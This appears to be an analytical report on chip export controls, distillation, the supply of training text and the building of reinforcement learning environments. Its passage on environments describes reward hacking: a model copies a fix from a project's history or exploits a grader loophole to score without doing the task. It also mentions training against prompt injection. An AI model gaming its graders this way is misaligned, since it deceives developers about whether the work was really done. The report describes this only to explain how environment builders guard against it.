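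According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule applies to chips for data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Since 19 November, a supplier has needed a licence for covered chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into such a data centre. "Significant" means a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. A data centre that takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips may also need a licence.

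That limit of 12 million TPP is low, equal to about 760 H100s or 330 B200s. That is fewer chips than the Allen Institute used to train Olmo 3, and less than 1/2,000 of the number OpenAI had access to at the end of 2025. At 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would need over ten years for a training run of 10^26 operations, the size at which several laws on frontier models begin to apply.

A Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of several unlinked data centres. This would work for serving customers, because each site can answer its own requests, but it would work poorly for a large training run, in which the chips must constantly exchange results.

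The rule also requires licences for covered chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The government added these countries because it fears that buyers there will pass chips on to China. The rule formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. Data centres that already supplied significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, so the full effect will not appear until next year. BIS is taking comments until 19 January.

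The rule may already be having an effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) links to coverage of Asian data centres seeking American customers to replace Chinese ones. Nvidia B300 rental prices fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. Falling Chinese demand would explain the drop, but rental prices can move by 7% in a month for other reasons. If Chinese demand is the cause, the rule is moving computing power to other developers instead of taking it out of use.

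Congress is considering bills that would go further than the November rule, which controls the chips and uses the supplier's need for a licence to influence whom a data centre serves. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would bring some remote use of chips, including chips inside the United States, directly under export control law. Cloud companies would have to check their customers' identities more carefully. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would press allied countries to match American limits on selling chipmaking machines to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in April, according to the Shenzhen government's trade bulletin, *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026).

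### China's draft controls on its own technology

China is also preparing export controls. On 16 October 2026, its ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with permission. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents designed for national defence. Companies would need permission to export some AI chip designs that place or stack several pieces of silicon in one package, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026).

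According to the Chinese magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026), a model would need permission if it is trained with at least 10^26 operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the individual weights), or ranks among the ten best in the world. Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion parameters.

The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. Technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers would also be exempt, which would cover Kimi K3's published weights. Baidu would need permission to transfer ERNIE 5.0 abroad because it has not published that model's weights. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing, as would Chinese companies that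 run their own computing centres overseas. Companies have had to register certain transfers since 16 October, and the public comment period closed on 15 November.

The draft mostly concerns what leaves China, so it has little effect on the supply of chips. It could still affect a Chinese company that trains abroad, because running an unreleased model on foreign machines may count as exporting it. The company could then need both Beijing's permission to move its model and an American licence for the chips.

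### Where Chinese developers get computing power

Huawei and other Chinese companies make AI chips, but they have limited access to the best chipmaking machines and memory. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that a million H200s would raise China's AI computing power by 250% compared with domestic chips alone, according to the blog Smart AI Trends' *AI Export Rules Split the Global Chip Market in Two* (2026). That implies the domestic chips provided about as much computing power as 400,000 H200s. OpenAI alone had more than four times as much at the end of 2025, and China's supply has to serve many developers.

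Smugglers also bring AI chips into China. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that they had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That range is so wide that it is hard to say how much smuggling weakens the controls. Smuggled chips are most useful in small groups, because a site with tens of thousands of them is hard to hide and hard to repair without Nvidia's help.

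Renting has been especially important to Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents the computing power for its training runs and prefers overseas providers. According to The Business Times' unnamed sources, the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power. This is the strongest available evidence that the November rule could be a real constraint, but it is a worst-case forecast, since Moonshot might get licences for some of its chips, find domestic ones or use what it has more efficiently.

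OpenAI can get more chips by outbidding other buyers, but under the export controls no one can legally buy a B200 at any price for a site in Beijing without a licence. Extra money still helps a little, because it can buy Huawei chips or H200s, or pay smugglers for the risk they take.

### Learning from a competitor's answers

Chinese developers can also reduce the computing power they need through distillation, in which they collect a stronger model's answers to many questions and train their own model to produce similar ones. This saves computing power because finding a good solution often takes much more computation than learning from one. In reinforcement learning, a model may need hundreds of attempts at a hard problem before one succeeds, while distillation gives it a successful attempt to learn from immediately.

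Distillation needs little output from the stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If each exchange had 2,000 tokens, they would total about 32 billion tokens, less than 1% of what the Allen Institute used to pre-train Olmo 3. The student model still needs chips for its own pre-training and for running once it is finished, so distillation replaces only part of the missing computing power. It also teaches mainly what the stronger model can already do, so it is more useful for catching up with that model than for overtaking it.

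American officials accused Moonshot in July of building Kimi K3 through distillation and threatened sanctions. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusation and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). American developers do distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

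OpenAI and Anthropic have since made distillation harder. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed that date, and an unnamed source told The Business Times that these safeguards were partly responsible. The American chip rule cannot explain much of that delay because it took effect only on 19 November, though it could delay the release further, into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Distillation therefore seems to have mattered a good deal to Z.AI, but only one source makes this claim.

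### Calculating the follower's lag

A simple formula converts an advantage in computing power into time. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by software efficiency. Suppose the leader has R times as much of it as the follower, and that it grows by a factor of g each year for both. The follower reaches the leader's present level after t years, when g^t = R. The lag in years is therefore

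t = ln(R) / ln(g)

With a tenfold advantage, the lag is one year if effective compute grows tenfold a year, and 2.1 years if it grows threefold.

| Leader's advantage (R) | Lag if g = 3 | Lag if g = 5 | Lag if g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 years | 0.4 years | 0.3 years |
| 5 | 1.5 years | 1.0 year | 0.7 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.4 years | 1.0 year |
| 30 | 3.1 years | 2.1 years | 1.5 years |

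Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency perhaps threefold, so g is about 12 to 15. At those rates, even a tenfold compute advantage gives a lead of only 10 or 11 months. Halving Moonshot's computing power would double R and add about three months to its lag.

Faster progress also shortens the follower's lag without narrowing the gap in ability. If AI researchers raised g from 10 to 20 for both sides, a tenfold advantage would amount to a lag of nine months instead of twelve, but each month would cover more progress.

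The formula assumes that both sides' effective compute grows equally fast, which may not be true under the controls. Suppose the follower's chip count stops increasing, so that its effective compute grows only threefold a year, through better software, while the leader's grows twelvefold. The leader's advantage then quadruples every year, and the follower's lag, meaning the time since the leader was at the follower's present level, grows by almost seven months a year. A control that cuts the follower's chips only once sets it back a few months, but the lag does not keep growing.

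The formula leaves out several other factors. The follower can reduce the lag without new chips by distilling the leader's models, copying its published methods or stealing its weights. It may also put a larger share of its computing into training because it has fewer customers to serve. Differences in data and staff matter too. The lag in training also does not measure how many copies of a finished model each side can run.

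Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. With g = 10, that lag corresponds to only about a fourfold advantage in chips. If the real advantage was larger, then distillation, copied methods or greater efficiency must have made up the difference.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, narrowed the gap further. Fortune (2026) reported Moonshot's claim that it performed "competitively" with Fable 5, which Anthropic had released in June. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reported that it ranked third on the Vals Index, an independent ranking, behind two Claude models. Comparing release dates understates the lag, because American companies keep their strongest models private for some time. Anthropic already had Mythos Preview, a model of the same class as Fable 5, in April.

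The gap may now widen to as much as nine months, according to *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026). Longer intervals between releases would also add to the lag. If each Moonshot model were four months behind at release, it would be ten months behind just before the next release on the old six-month schedule, and sixteen months behind on a yearly one.

### Whether the controls preserve a lead

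Supporters of the controls can point to the large difference in chips, Moonshot's own forecast and the delay at Z.AI. They can also answer the objection that Chinese models kept improving after 2022. The early rules let Nvidia sell slightly weaker chips, and rented data centres stayed open until November 2026, so nobody has yet seen what happens when BIS closes most routes at once. On this view, a lead of even a few months is valuable because the leader could use it to test dangerous abilities or protect important software before others have the same models.

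Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers the customers they most need to build an industry, ones with no alternative. A Chinese developer that could buy Nvidia chips would have little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's. Once it has rewritten its software, it may not return to Nvidia, and the United States will have lost both the sales and the ability to cut off supply. But Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China, even after the United States allowed its sale in 2025, so part of that protected market would exist without American controls. More demand also doesn't give Chinese chipmakers the machines they lack, and new factories take years to build.

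A shortage of chips also makes efficient methods more valuable. On 23 November Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. This helps Z.AI in the short run, but it gives China a lasting advantage only if American developers can't copy the design. Chinese developers publish many of their methods, and a company with ten times the chips could adopt the same design and keep its hardware advantage.

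The case for the controls is therefore stronger than the critics' case over the next year or two, but weaker over a decade. Much depends on whether BIS keeps its present policy. It blocked H200 sales for years and then reopened them in a single month, and a Chinese company that expects another reversal has less reason to switch to domestic chips.

### Licences and AI labour

Unlimited AI labour would hardly speed up an export licence, because officials would still have to agree on whether the buyer should have the chip. Their agreement depends on trade talks, relations with Beijing and pressure from Congress. More analysis might inform that decision but wouldn't force officials to make it. The government can change its policy in a day, so this constraint can end much faster than a shortage of factories.

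AI labour can do more to reduce the number of chips a developer needs, by making experiments and code more efficient. It may be especially useful for Chinese chips, because software developed over years for Nvidia's chips must be adapted to run on Huawei's, and AI is good at adapting code.

But AI labour also runs on chips. In the Cobb-Douglas formula with equal exponents, a company with as many human researchers as its competitor but a tenth of the chips makes software progress about a third as fast. If AI systems running on those chips did all the research, the company would also have a tenth of the labour, and its progress would be a tenth as fast. It could avoid some of this slowdown by copying published methods or renting AI labour from abroad, though the US government may restrict such renting. Chan reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals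 from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but later lifted the restriction.

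## Finding enough high-quality text

A company needs more text to make full use of more chips in pre-training, because the larger models it can train need more examples to learn from. Researchers at DeepMind found in 2022 that a fixed amount of training compute produces the best model with about 20 tokens of text for each of the model's weights. Under that rule, the best dataset size grows with the square root of training compute, so a run with four times the compute needs twice the text. Training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so datasets would have to slightly more than double each year to keep up. Many developers use more than 20 tokens per weight, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run for customers.

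### What makes text high-quality

Developers have no agreed measure of quality for training text and mostly judge it by results. They consider one collection better than another if a model trained on the same amount of text from it performs better. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes in unusual detail how Microsoft prepares its text. Programs extract the text from web pages and PDFs, which is difficult because standard tools often lose equations and code. The programs also filter out spam and other unwanted material, and small AI models sort the rest by topic, educational level and quality.

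The programs also remove duplicates, first exact copies, then pages that are at least 80% alike, and then documents that different people wrote independently but with nearly the same content, such as solutions to a common programming exercise. A large model that sees a passage too often tends to memorise it instead of learning the idea behind it.

To decide how much of each kind of text to use, Microsoft then trained several thousand small models on different mixtures and settled on one that is 55% code. Small tests can mislead here too. For an earlier model, Microsoft compared a mixture rich in science with one rich in code. The science mixture gave better science results in small models. But in a model that uses 23 billion weights for each token, trained on 20 trillion tokens, the code mixture overtook it halfway through training. Microsoft suspects that the large model had less to gain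 from two science sources that were well written but repetitive, which made up 11.8% of the science mixture and 0.3% of the code mixture.

Better text may matter more than better model designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, combined model recipes from each year between 2019 and 2025 with text collections from each of those years. It attributes most of the improvement to data, though it covers only pre-training at a fairly small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that most gains in software efficiency might come from better data. If so, a developer can make progress for some time with the same amount of text by preparing it better.

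### Epoch AI's estimate of the stock

In June 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the effective stock of public text written by people was about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It expected with 80% confidence that developers would first use the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

The calculation comes from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), which the team revised for the 2024 estimate. They estimated that Google's index holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. These middle values give about 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number raised the middle estimate to 510 trillion, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

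Two adjustments turn this raw total into an effective stock. Only 10% to 40% of web text is good enough to train on, but developers can train on that part more than once, which the team estimated could be as useful as having up to five times as much text. For example, if a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens is usable and repetition triples its value, the effective stock is about 300 trillion tokens, though only about 100 trillion are distinct.

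The estimate leaves out AI-generated text, private messages, most social media posts, images and video. Epoch AI thought that legal problems and competition between platforms would prevent large-scale use of private text. It also thought that synthetic text had reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding.

In its first forecast, in 2022, Epoch AI wrongly predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It moved the median date to 2028 after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could beat hand-picked sources, and that repeating text did little harm. The first finding raised Epoch's estimate of the available text fivefold, and the second raised it by another two to five times.

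### How the estimate has held up

The 2024 forecast was that datasets would grow about 2.4-fold a year from about 10 trillion tokens, which implies 24 trillion by mid-2025 and 58 trillion by mid-2026. *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* (Tramel, 2026) lists the dataset sizes that developers have disclosed. Meta's Llama 4 Scout used about 40 trillion tokens and Alibaba's Qwen3 used 36 trillion, both by May 2025, so datasets were ahead of the forecast. Since then the disclosed sizes have stopped rising. Zhipu's GLM-5 used 28.5 trillion tokens in February 2026, and Microsoft's model used 30 trillion in June.

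Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion tokens for gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in August 2025. No other entry exceeds 36 trillion. OpenAI says little about its datasets, so the figure is hard to check, but it suggests that the largest companies may use far more text than companies that publish details about their data.

Datasets could have stopped growing because developers ran out of good text, or because they found better uses for their chips, such as reinforcement learning. Microsoft's figures support both explanations, because mathematical text was already scarce for its model but general web text was not a bottleneck. Microsoft used the average web document only 0.55 times in training, and only 6% of its general multilingual text. But it had only about 300 billion tokens of high-quality mathematics, which it repeated more than five times on average.

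Microsoft's collection also provides a rough check on the stock of text. After filtering, it had 29.2 trillion distinct tokens from all sources. Using each token four times would give 117 trillion, near the bottom of Epoch AI's range. A less strict developer could find more, because Microsoft tried to remove AI-generated text, avoided sites known for piracy and respected websites' instructions to crawlers.

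### Calculating the years left

Suppose datasets now contain D tokens, the effective stock is S, and datasets grow by a factor of g each year. They reach the stock after t years, when D × g^t = S. The time left is

t = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

Microsoft's figure of 30 trillion tokens is a suitable value for D because it includes repeated tokens, as the effective stock does. If the stock is 300 trillion tokens and D grows 2.4-fold a year, t is ln(10)/ln(2.4), or 2.6 years. Counting from June 2026, developers would use the whole stock in early 2029.

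| Yearly growth of datasets | Years left if the stock is 100 trillion | 300 trillion | 1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7-fold | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 2.4-fold | 1.4 | 2.6 | 4.0 |
| 1.5-fold | 3.0 | 5.7 | 8.6 |
| 1.2-fold | 6.6 | 12.6 | 19.2 |

The top row uses the 3.7-fold yearly growth Epoch AI measured for language datasets over the longer term. At 2.4-fold growth, a stock ten times as large lasts only 2.6 years longer. Slower growth makes a bigger difference. If datasets grow 1.5-fold a year, the middle estimate lasts until early 2032, and at 1.2-fold until about 2039. The same calculation with Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens in April 2025 would have put the date in mid-2027, so the pause in growth since then has already delayed it by about a year and a half.

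The stock of text also grows, by 0% to 10% a year according to Villalobos and colleagues. This hardly matters when datasets double each year, but it would matter a good deal if they grew by only 20% a year.

Progress would continue after the text ran out, because developers could train larger models on the same dataset. Epoch AI calculated that this could bring gains equivalent to up to about 100 times more training compute before levelling off.

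### Repeating text

The easiest way to get more from a limited supply of text is to train on it again. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which about four passes through a dataset were almost as good as new text. Repetition continued to bring meaningful gains up to about sixteen passes and stopped helping at forty. Microsoft allowed no more than eight passes through any dataset.

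Extra computing power does little to raise these limits if developers keep using standard methods. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights on only 200 million tokens. Repeating those tokens enough times made the models worse at predicting new text. Models ten times as large did only slightly better, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

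Other methods get more out of each pass through the text. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) cites work showing that text remains useful for much longer if developers make memorising harder during training or average the predictions of several models. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies altering the text during training so that the model never sees exactly the same text twice. It used 75 million tokens, a 400,000th of what Microsoft used, and leaves larger models to future work. Microsoft's run suggests that some of these methods work at scale. Microsoft randomly switched off 15% of the signals between layers during training, which is unusual for a large language model, and found that this helped, along with its other safeguards against memorising.

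### Rewriting and inventing text

AI can also turn one document into several, for example by rewriting a rambling web page as a clear explanation or as questions and answers. *Thinking Augmented Pre-training* (2025) tested a version of this with two models of 8 billion weights, each trained on 40 billion tokens. One made four passes over the same 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. The other made one pass over text from the same source with AI-written reasoning added. The first model's scores levelled off, while the second's kept improving, especially in mathematics. Some of the gain may have come from the AI that wrote the reasoning, which must have been trained on far more than 10 billion tokens. In that case, the method partly transfers knowledge from an existing model, much as distillation does.

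Developers already rewrite text on a very large scale. Nvidia rewrote web pages of fairly good quality using five prompts, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens for its Nemotron 3 Nano model, according to Tramel. About 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens Arcee used for Trinity Large were synthetic, most of them based on web text. Microsoft used no synthetic text in pre-training, and its model still competes with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 on many benchmarks. Synthetic text is therefore useful but not yet necessary for a strong model.

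Training only on synthetic text has a shorter record. Microsoft's Phi-1.5, a small model from 2023, learned from 30 billion tokens and matched models ten times its size on common-sense reasoning. But Vintage Data's *Synthetic Pretraining* notes that Microsoft soon went back to mixing in human text. In late 2025 the company Pleias trained two very small models entirely on synthetic text generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) proposes a fully synthetic recipe with a single training stage. This work doesn't settle whether a frontier model could be trained without human text.

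The best-known risk is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models gradually lose variety. Suppose a fact appears in one in a million training documents, and a model writes a million documents that mention it at the same rate on average. There is about a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, and a successor trained only on those documents could not learn it. Each further generation loses more of the rare material. The AI Downside's *Model Collapse* (2026) describes experiments, published in *Nature* in 2024, that found this effect in several types of model. It also reports that the Pew Research Center found traces of AI writing in over a third of the pages added to the web since ChatGPT came out.

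Collapse is a serious problem for developers that train on AI text indiscriminately, but much less so for those that keep their human text and add synthetic text to it. Villalobos and colleagues cite several studies in which such mixing reduced the damage. Developers can also discard bad examples when a computer can check them, for instance by testing whether a program runs or a proof is valid. No comparable test exists for a synthetic history essay, where an error may pass every filter. AI pages on the web make filtering harder, but they don't remove the older pages that developers have already saved.

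### Video, old books and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the web's images are equivalent to about 300 trillion tokens and its video to 1,350 trillion, counting 30 tokens for each image or second of video. They concluded that neither would prevent a shortage. These counts probably exaggerate how much text video can replace, because a second of video of an empty street teaches a language model very little. Developers do use these sources, however. For example, Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 by further training an earlier model on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens.

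Printed books are much better but much scarcer. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) describes a company that offers AI developers pre-2022 books, which are free of AI text, in orders of 1,000 to a million. Booksellers' sales rose fivefold within months, according to AGI-Signal's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026). If a book has 100,000 words, or about 125,000 tokens, a million books add 125 billion tokens. That is only 0.4% of Microsoft's training run, but about a fifth as much as all the distinct text Microsoft had from books and journals.

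Private text is the largest reserve. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that social platforms and messaging apps each hold around 1,000 trillion tokens. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* argues that developers have used up only the text that was easy to get. But even using all these posts and messages would delay a shortage by only about a year and a half at the growth rates in the 2024 forecast. They are also hard to use because people did not write them for AI training, several competing companies control them, and much of the content is poor. A company can more easily use conversations on its own service, as Meta planned to do with its chatbots.

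### What copyright law allows

In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's training on books without permission was fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and that the company could also scan printed books it had bought. The judge did not excuse Anthropic for building a library of pirated copies, and in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. Buying and scanning old books is therefore much safer legally than downloading them from a pirate site.

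The other judge ruled for Meta, but mainly because the authors who sued it offered too little evidence. The judge suggested that training would often be illegal where the model's output could flood the market for the original works. Neither ruling binds other judges, and courts abroad may be stricter. In November 2025 a court in Munich ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them.

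If developers had to pay for all their text at the settlement price of $3,000 for 125,000 tokens, 30 trillion tokens would cost $720 billion. That price is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary licence, because it reflects a penalty for piracy and most web pages are worth far less than a book. On similar terms, though, a developer could afford to license selected material but not the whole web.

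Owners are also setting more conditions. *Something changed in how AI gets fed* (Lorica, 2026) describes an academic publisher that made selected books available for AI research products to search for passages when a user asks a question. A developer would need separate permission to train on the books. Microsoft buys some datasets under commercial agreements, and it checks who owns the material and what uses the owner allows.

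### What AI labour can and cannot supply

AI already speeds up most text preparation. The Korean developer SK Telecom uses a model to extract text from PDFs, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Microsoft uses language models to select the useful parts of difficult pages, but only lets them keep or delete text so that they can't add their own. With unlimited AI labour, developers could inspect every document closely and write a custom extraction program for each important website. They would still need chips to run the models and test the resulting data mixtures.

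AI labour could also find the owners of millions of works and draft a licence for each, but the owners would still have to agree. A publisher can sign in weeks if the offer is good enough, but some owners will refuse at any realistic price.

Buying new human writing is harder. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours every day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is roughly 90 trillion tokens, less than a third of the middle estimate of the stock, and little of the text would be good because the typists would be tired. Governments can gather existing text that is hard to reach. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, and Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

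AI may even reduce the supply of new writing. Programmers used to post more than 200,000 questions a month on the website Stack Overflow. Within two years of ChatGPT's release, the number had fallen below 50,000, according to ifanr's *AI正在吃光互联网，可我们快没东西喂它了* (2026). Programmers now ask AI many of those questions privately, so the answers no longer become public text. Models can partly make up for this loss by running code and learning from the result. For skills with no such test, AI developers increasingly pay experts to demonstrate their work.

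## Gathering data on skilled work

Published text mostly contains the results of skilled work. The web has many finished financial models, for example, but few records of the steps an analyst took to build one. Forethought notes that, to get such data, OpenAI has reportedly paid more than 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as training examples. Experts also write rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain, so that an AI model can score work that no simple program can check.

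Developers also need reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks where a model acts and learns from the score it receives. Barber and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at environment companies and AI developers and concluded that creating good environments had become a key bottleneck. The first environments covered mathematics and coding, but developers now also want ones that simulate office work, such as filing expense reports or updating customer records. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a start-up that builds such environments.

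### Building and checking an environment

Mechanize, which sells environments to AI companies, compares a task to a take-home test for job applicants. Each task has a prompt, enough time and space to work, and a grader that scores the result. To make a simple coding task, a builder copies a version of a software project that has a known bug, gives the model tools to change the code, and uses the project's own tests as the grader. For office work, the builder might copy a spreadsheet program and ask for a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a correct one. One copy of the program can support hundreds of tasks.

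The model attempts each task many times and learns nothing if every attempt gets the same score. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to pass at least 2% or 3% of the time. At a 2% pass rate, 64 attempts would all fail about 27% of the time (0.98^64), so the model would sometimes learn nothing even from an acceptable task. If the model never passes, the task may be impossible, which the builder can check by having another expert try it without seeing the answer. Once the model passes about 70% of the time, a developer may switch to harder tasks.

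The interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which the model gets a high score without doing the task. In a coding task, it might find the real fix later in the project's history and copy it. If a model solves a task properly in 2% of attempts and exploits a loophole in the grading in another 1%, a third of the attempts that training reinforces are reward hacks. The environment's builder has to find the loophole, close it and run the task again, often many times. Other environments are poor because the builder had an AI write a quick copy of a website and left it full of bugs.

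| Item | Usual price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000 |
| One unusually complex software task | up to about $20,000 |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |

A developer pays four to five times as much for an environment that its competitors can't use. It also pays for the computing each time it trains on a task. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts this at $480 per training run, assuming 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five runs would cost $2,400. A developer's own cost per token may be lower, but a bad task is a poor bargain even at $200, because the computing can cost more than the task.

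Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year, according to a 2025 press report that Barber and Denain cite. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. OpenAI is projected to spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026, so money is not the main limit on buying environments.

Skilled builders are harder to get. In July 2026, Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* quoted Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several frontier developers. Some of these environments train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. Designing them takes people who are very good at such attacks. McIntyre said there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire," and that a company that tries to expand too quickly will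 "just produce slop."

One founder told Barber and Denain that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is hard. How easy they are to find depends on the skill, since there are far more good accountants than people who can break into a frontier model. Checking is difficult in either case. For example, a contractor may secretly have an AI write the task, so the developer pays for something its own model could have produced.

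AI labour can already write much of an environment's code, propose tasks and search graders for loopholes. With unlimited AI labour, a coding environment might take hours instead of the week that an engineer at Mechanize spends on one. AI labour would save less time where only an expert can recognise good work. In 2025, Redwood Research's *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* called a sudden jump in progress from better environments unlikely. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled since then, but METR's published findings do not show how much environments contributed.

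### Why models need so much practice

Developers need all these tasks because AI has low sample efficiency, meaning it needs far more data than a person to learn a skill. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Microsoft's 30 trillion training tokens are 150,000 times as many. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel thinks Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 times as much data, even counting all of the teenager's earlier life as training.

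Patel rejects the objection that evolution did most of a person's training in advance, because the human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to store the equivalent of a frontier model's weights, which take up terabytes. Evolution more likely supplied a good way of learning. Larger models learn from less data, but Patel calculates from DeepMind's 2022 results that even an infinitely large model would reduce the data needed only about tenfold.

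Low sample efficiency matters less for common tasks, because a developer can spread the cost of training a model on, say, millions of accounting problems over billions of uses. It matters much more for rare tasks and for jobs in which the work changes from day to day. For those jobs, developers plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers find a more efficient way for models to learn.

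### Forethought's three shortages

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026) examines whether a lack of data could prevent that plan from working. It distinguishes shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. When quantity is short, the developer needs more of a kind of data it already has, such as coding tasks of the same difficulty. When quality is short, the data covers the right skill but doesn't show it done well enough. A shortage of coverage means the data doesn't include the skill at all, as with operating a particular factory machine. Forethought considers each shortage in three phases of AI progress.

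| Phase | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training | Already reduces the gains from larger pre-training | Developers may need data on many parts of research work |
| Software intelligence explosion | Not significant | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | New techniques have no human writing about them |
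| Wide deployment | No separate shortage | No separate shortage | Missing for most jobs at first, but quick to gather in competitive industries |

Forethought thinks data could significantly delay the first phase. Developers have plenty of code but few records of how a good researcher decides what to try. If training an AI on one research task does little to improve its performance on others, developers will have to build training environments for most research tasks.

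Evidence from November suggests that any shortage of good text for pre-training is not yet severe, at least for code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses how well 13 OpenAI models predict a fixed sample of the company's code. Since early 2026, the models' error has fallen about seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025. This doesn't refute Forethought, because progress might have been faster still with more good text, and code is easier to obtain than examples of research judgement.

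Forethought expects no serious shortage in the quantity of data in the second phase. Better software lets a developer reach the same ability with less data, and researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. Some software improvements work only in larger training runs, but Forethought counts that as a limit on computing power. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) judges its effect small.

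### Two slowdowns

Data becomes harder to improve once it is better than the best human work. If a developer wants to teach a model to build a spreadsheet program, an existing program provides both the goal and a way to check the result. To teach the model to build a better program than any that exists, the developer, or its AI, has to invent the goal and the test. Forethought thinks this is possible, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and reinforcement learning already produces some solutions that no person could have demonstrated. But inventing the goal and the test takes more thinking, and therefore more computing power.

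The other slowdown affects new techniques. Today's models can work with the transformer, the design behind most language models, because they were trained on millions of posts, tutorials and programs that explain or use it. If an AI researcher invents a replacement, the next model may have only a few write-ups to learn from. AI researchers might therefore match people on old techniques but fall behind on new ones. A developer could have AI write thousands of varied examples, but that takes computing power, and models often learn less from them than from human writing. Forethought calls this burden a "paradigm tax".

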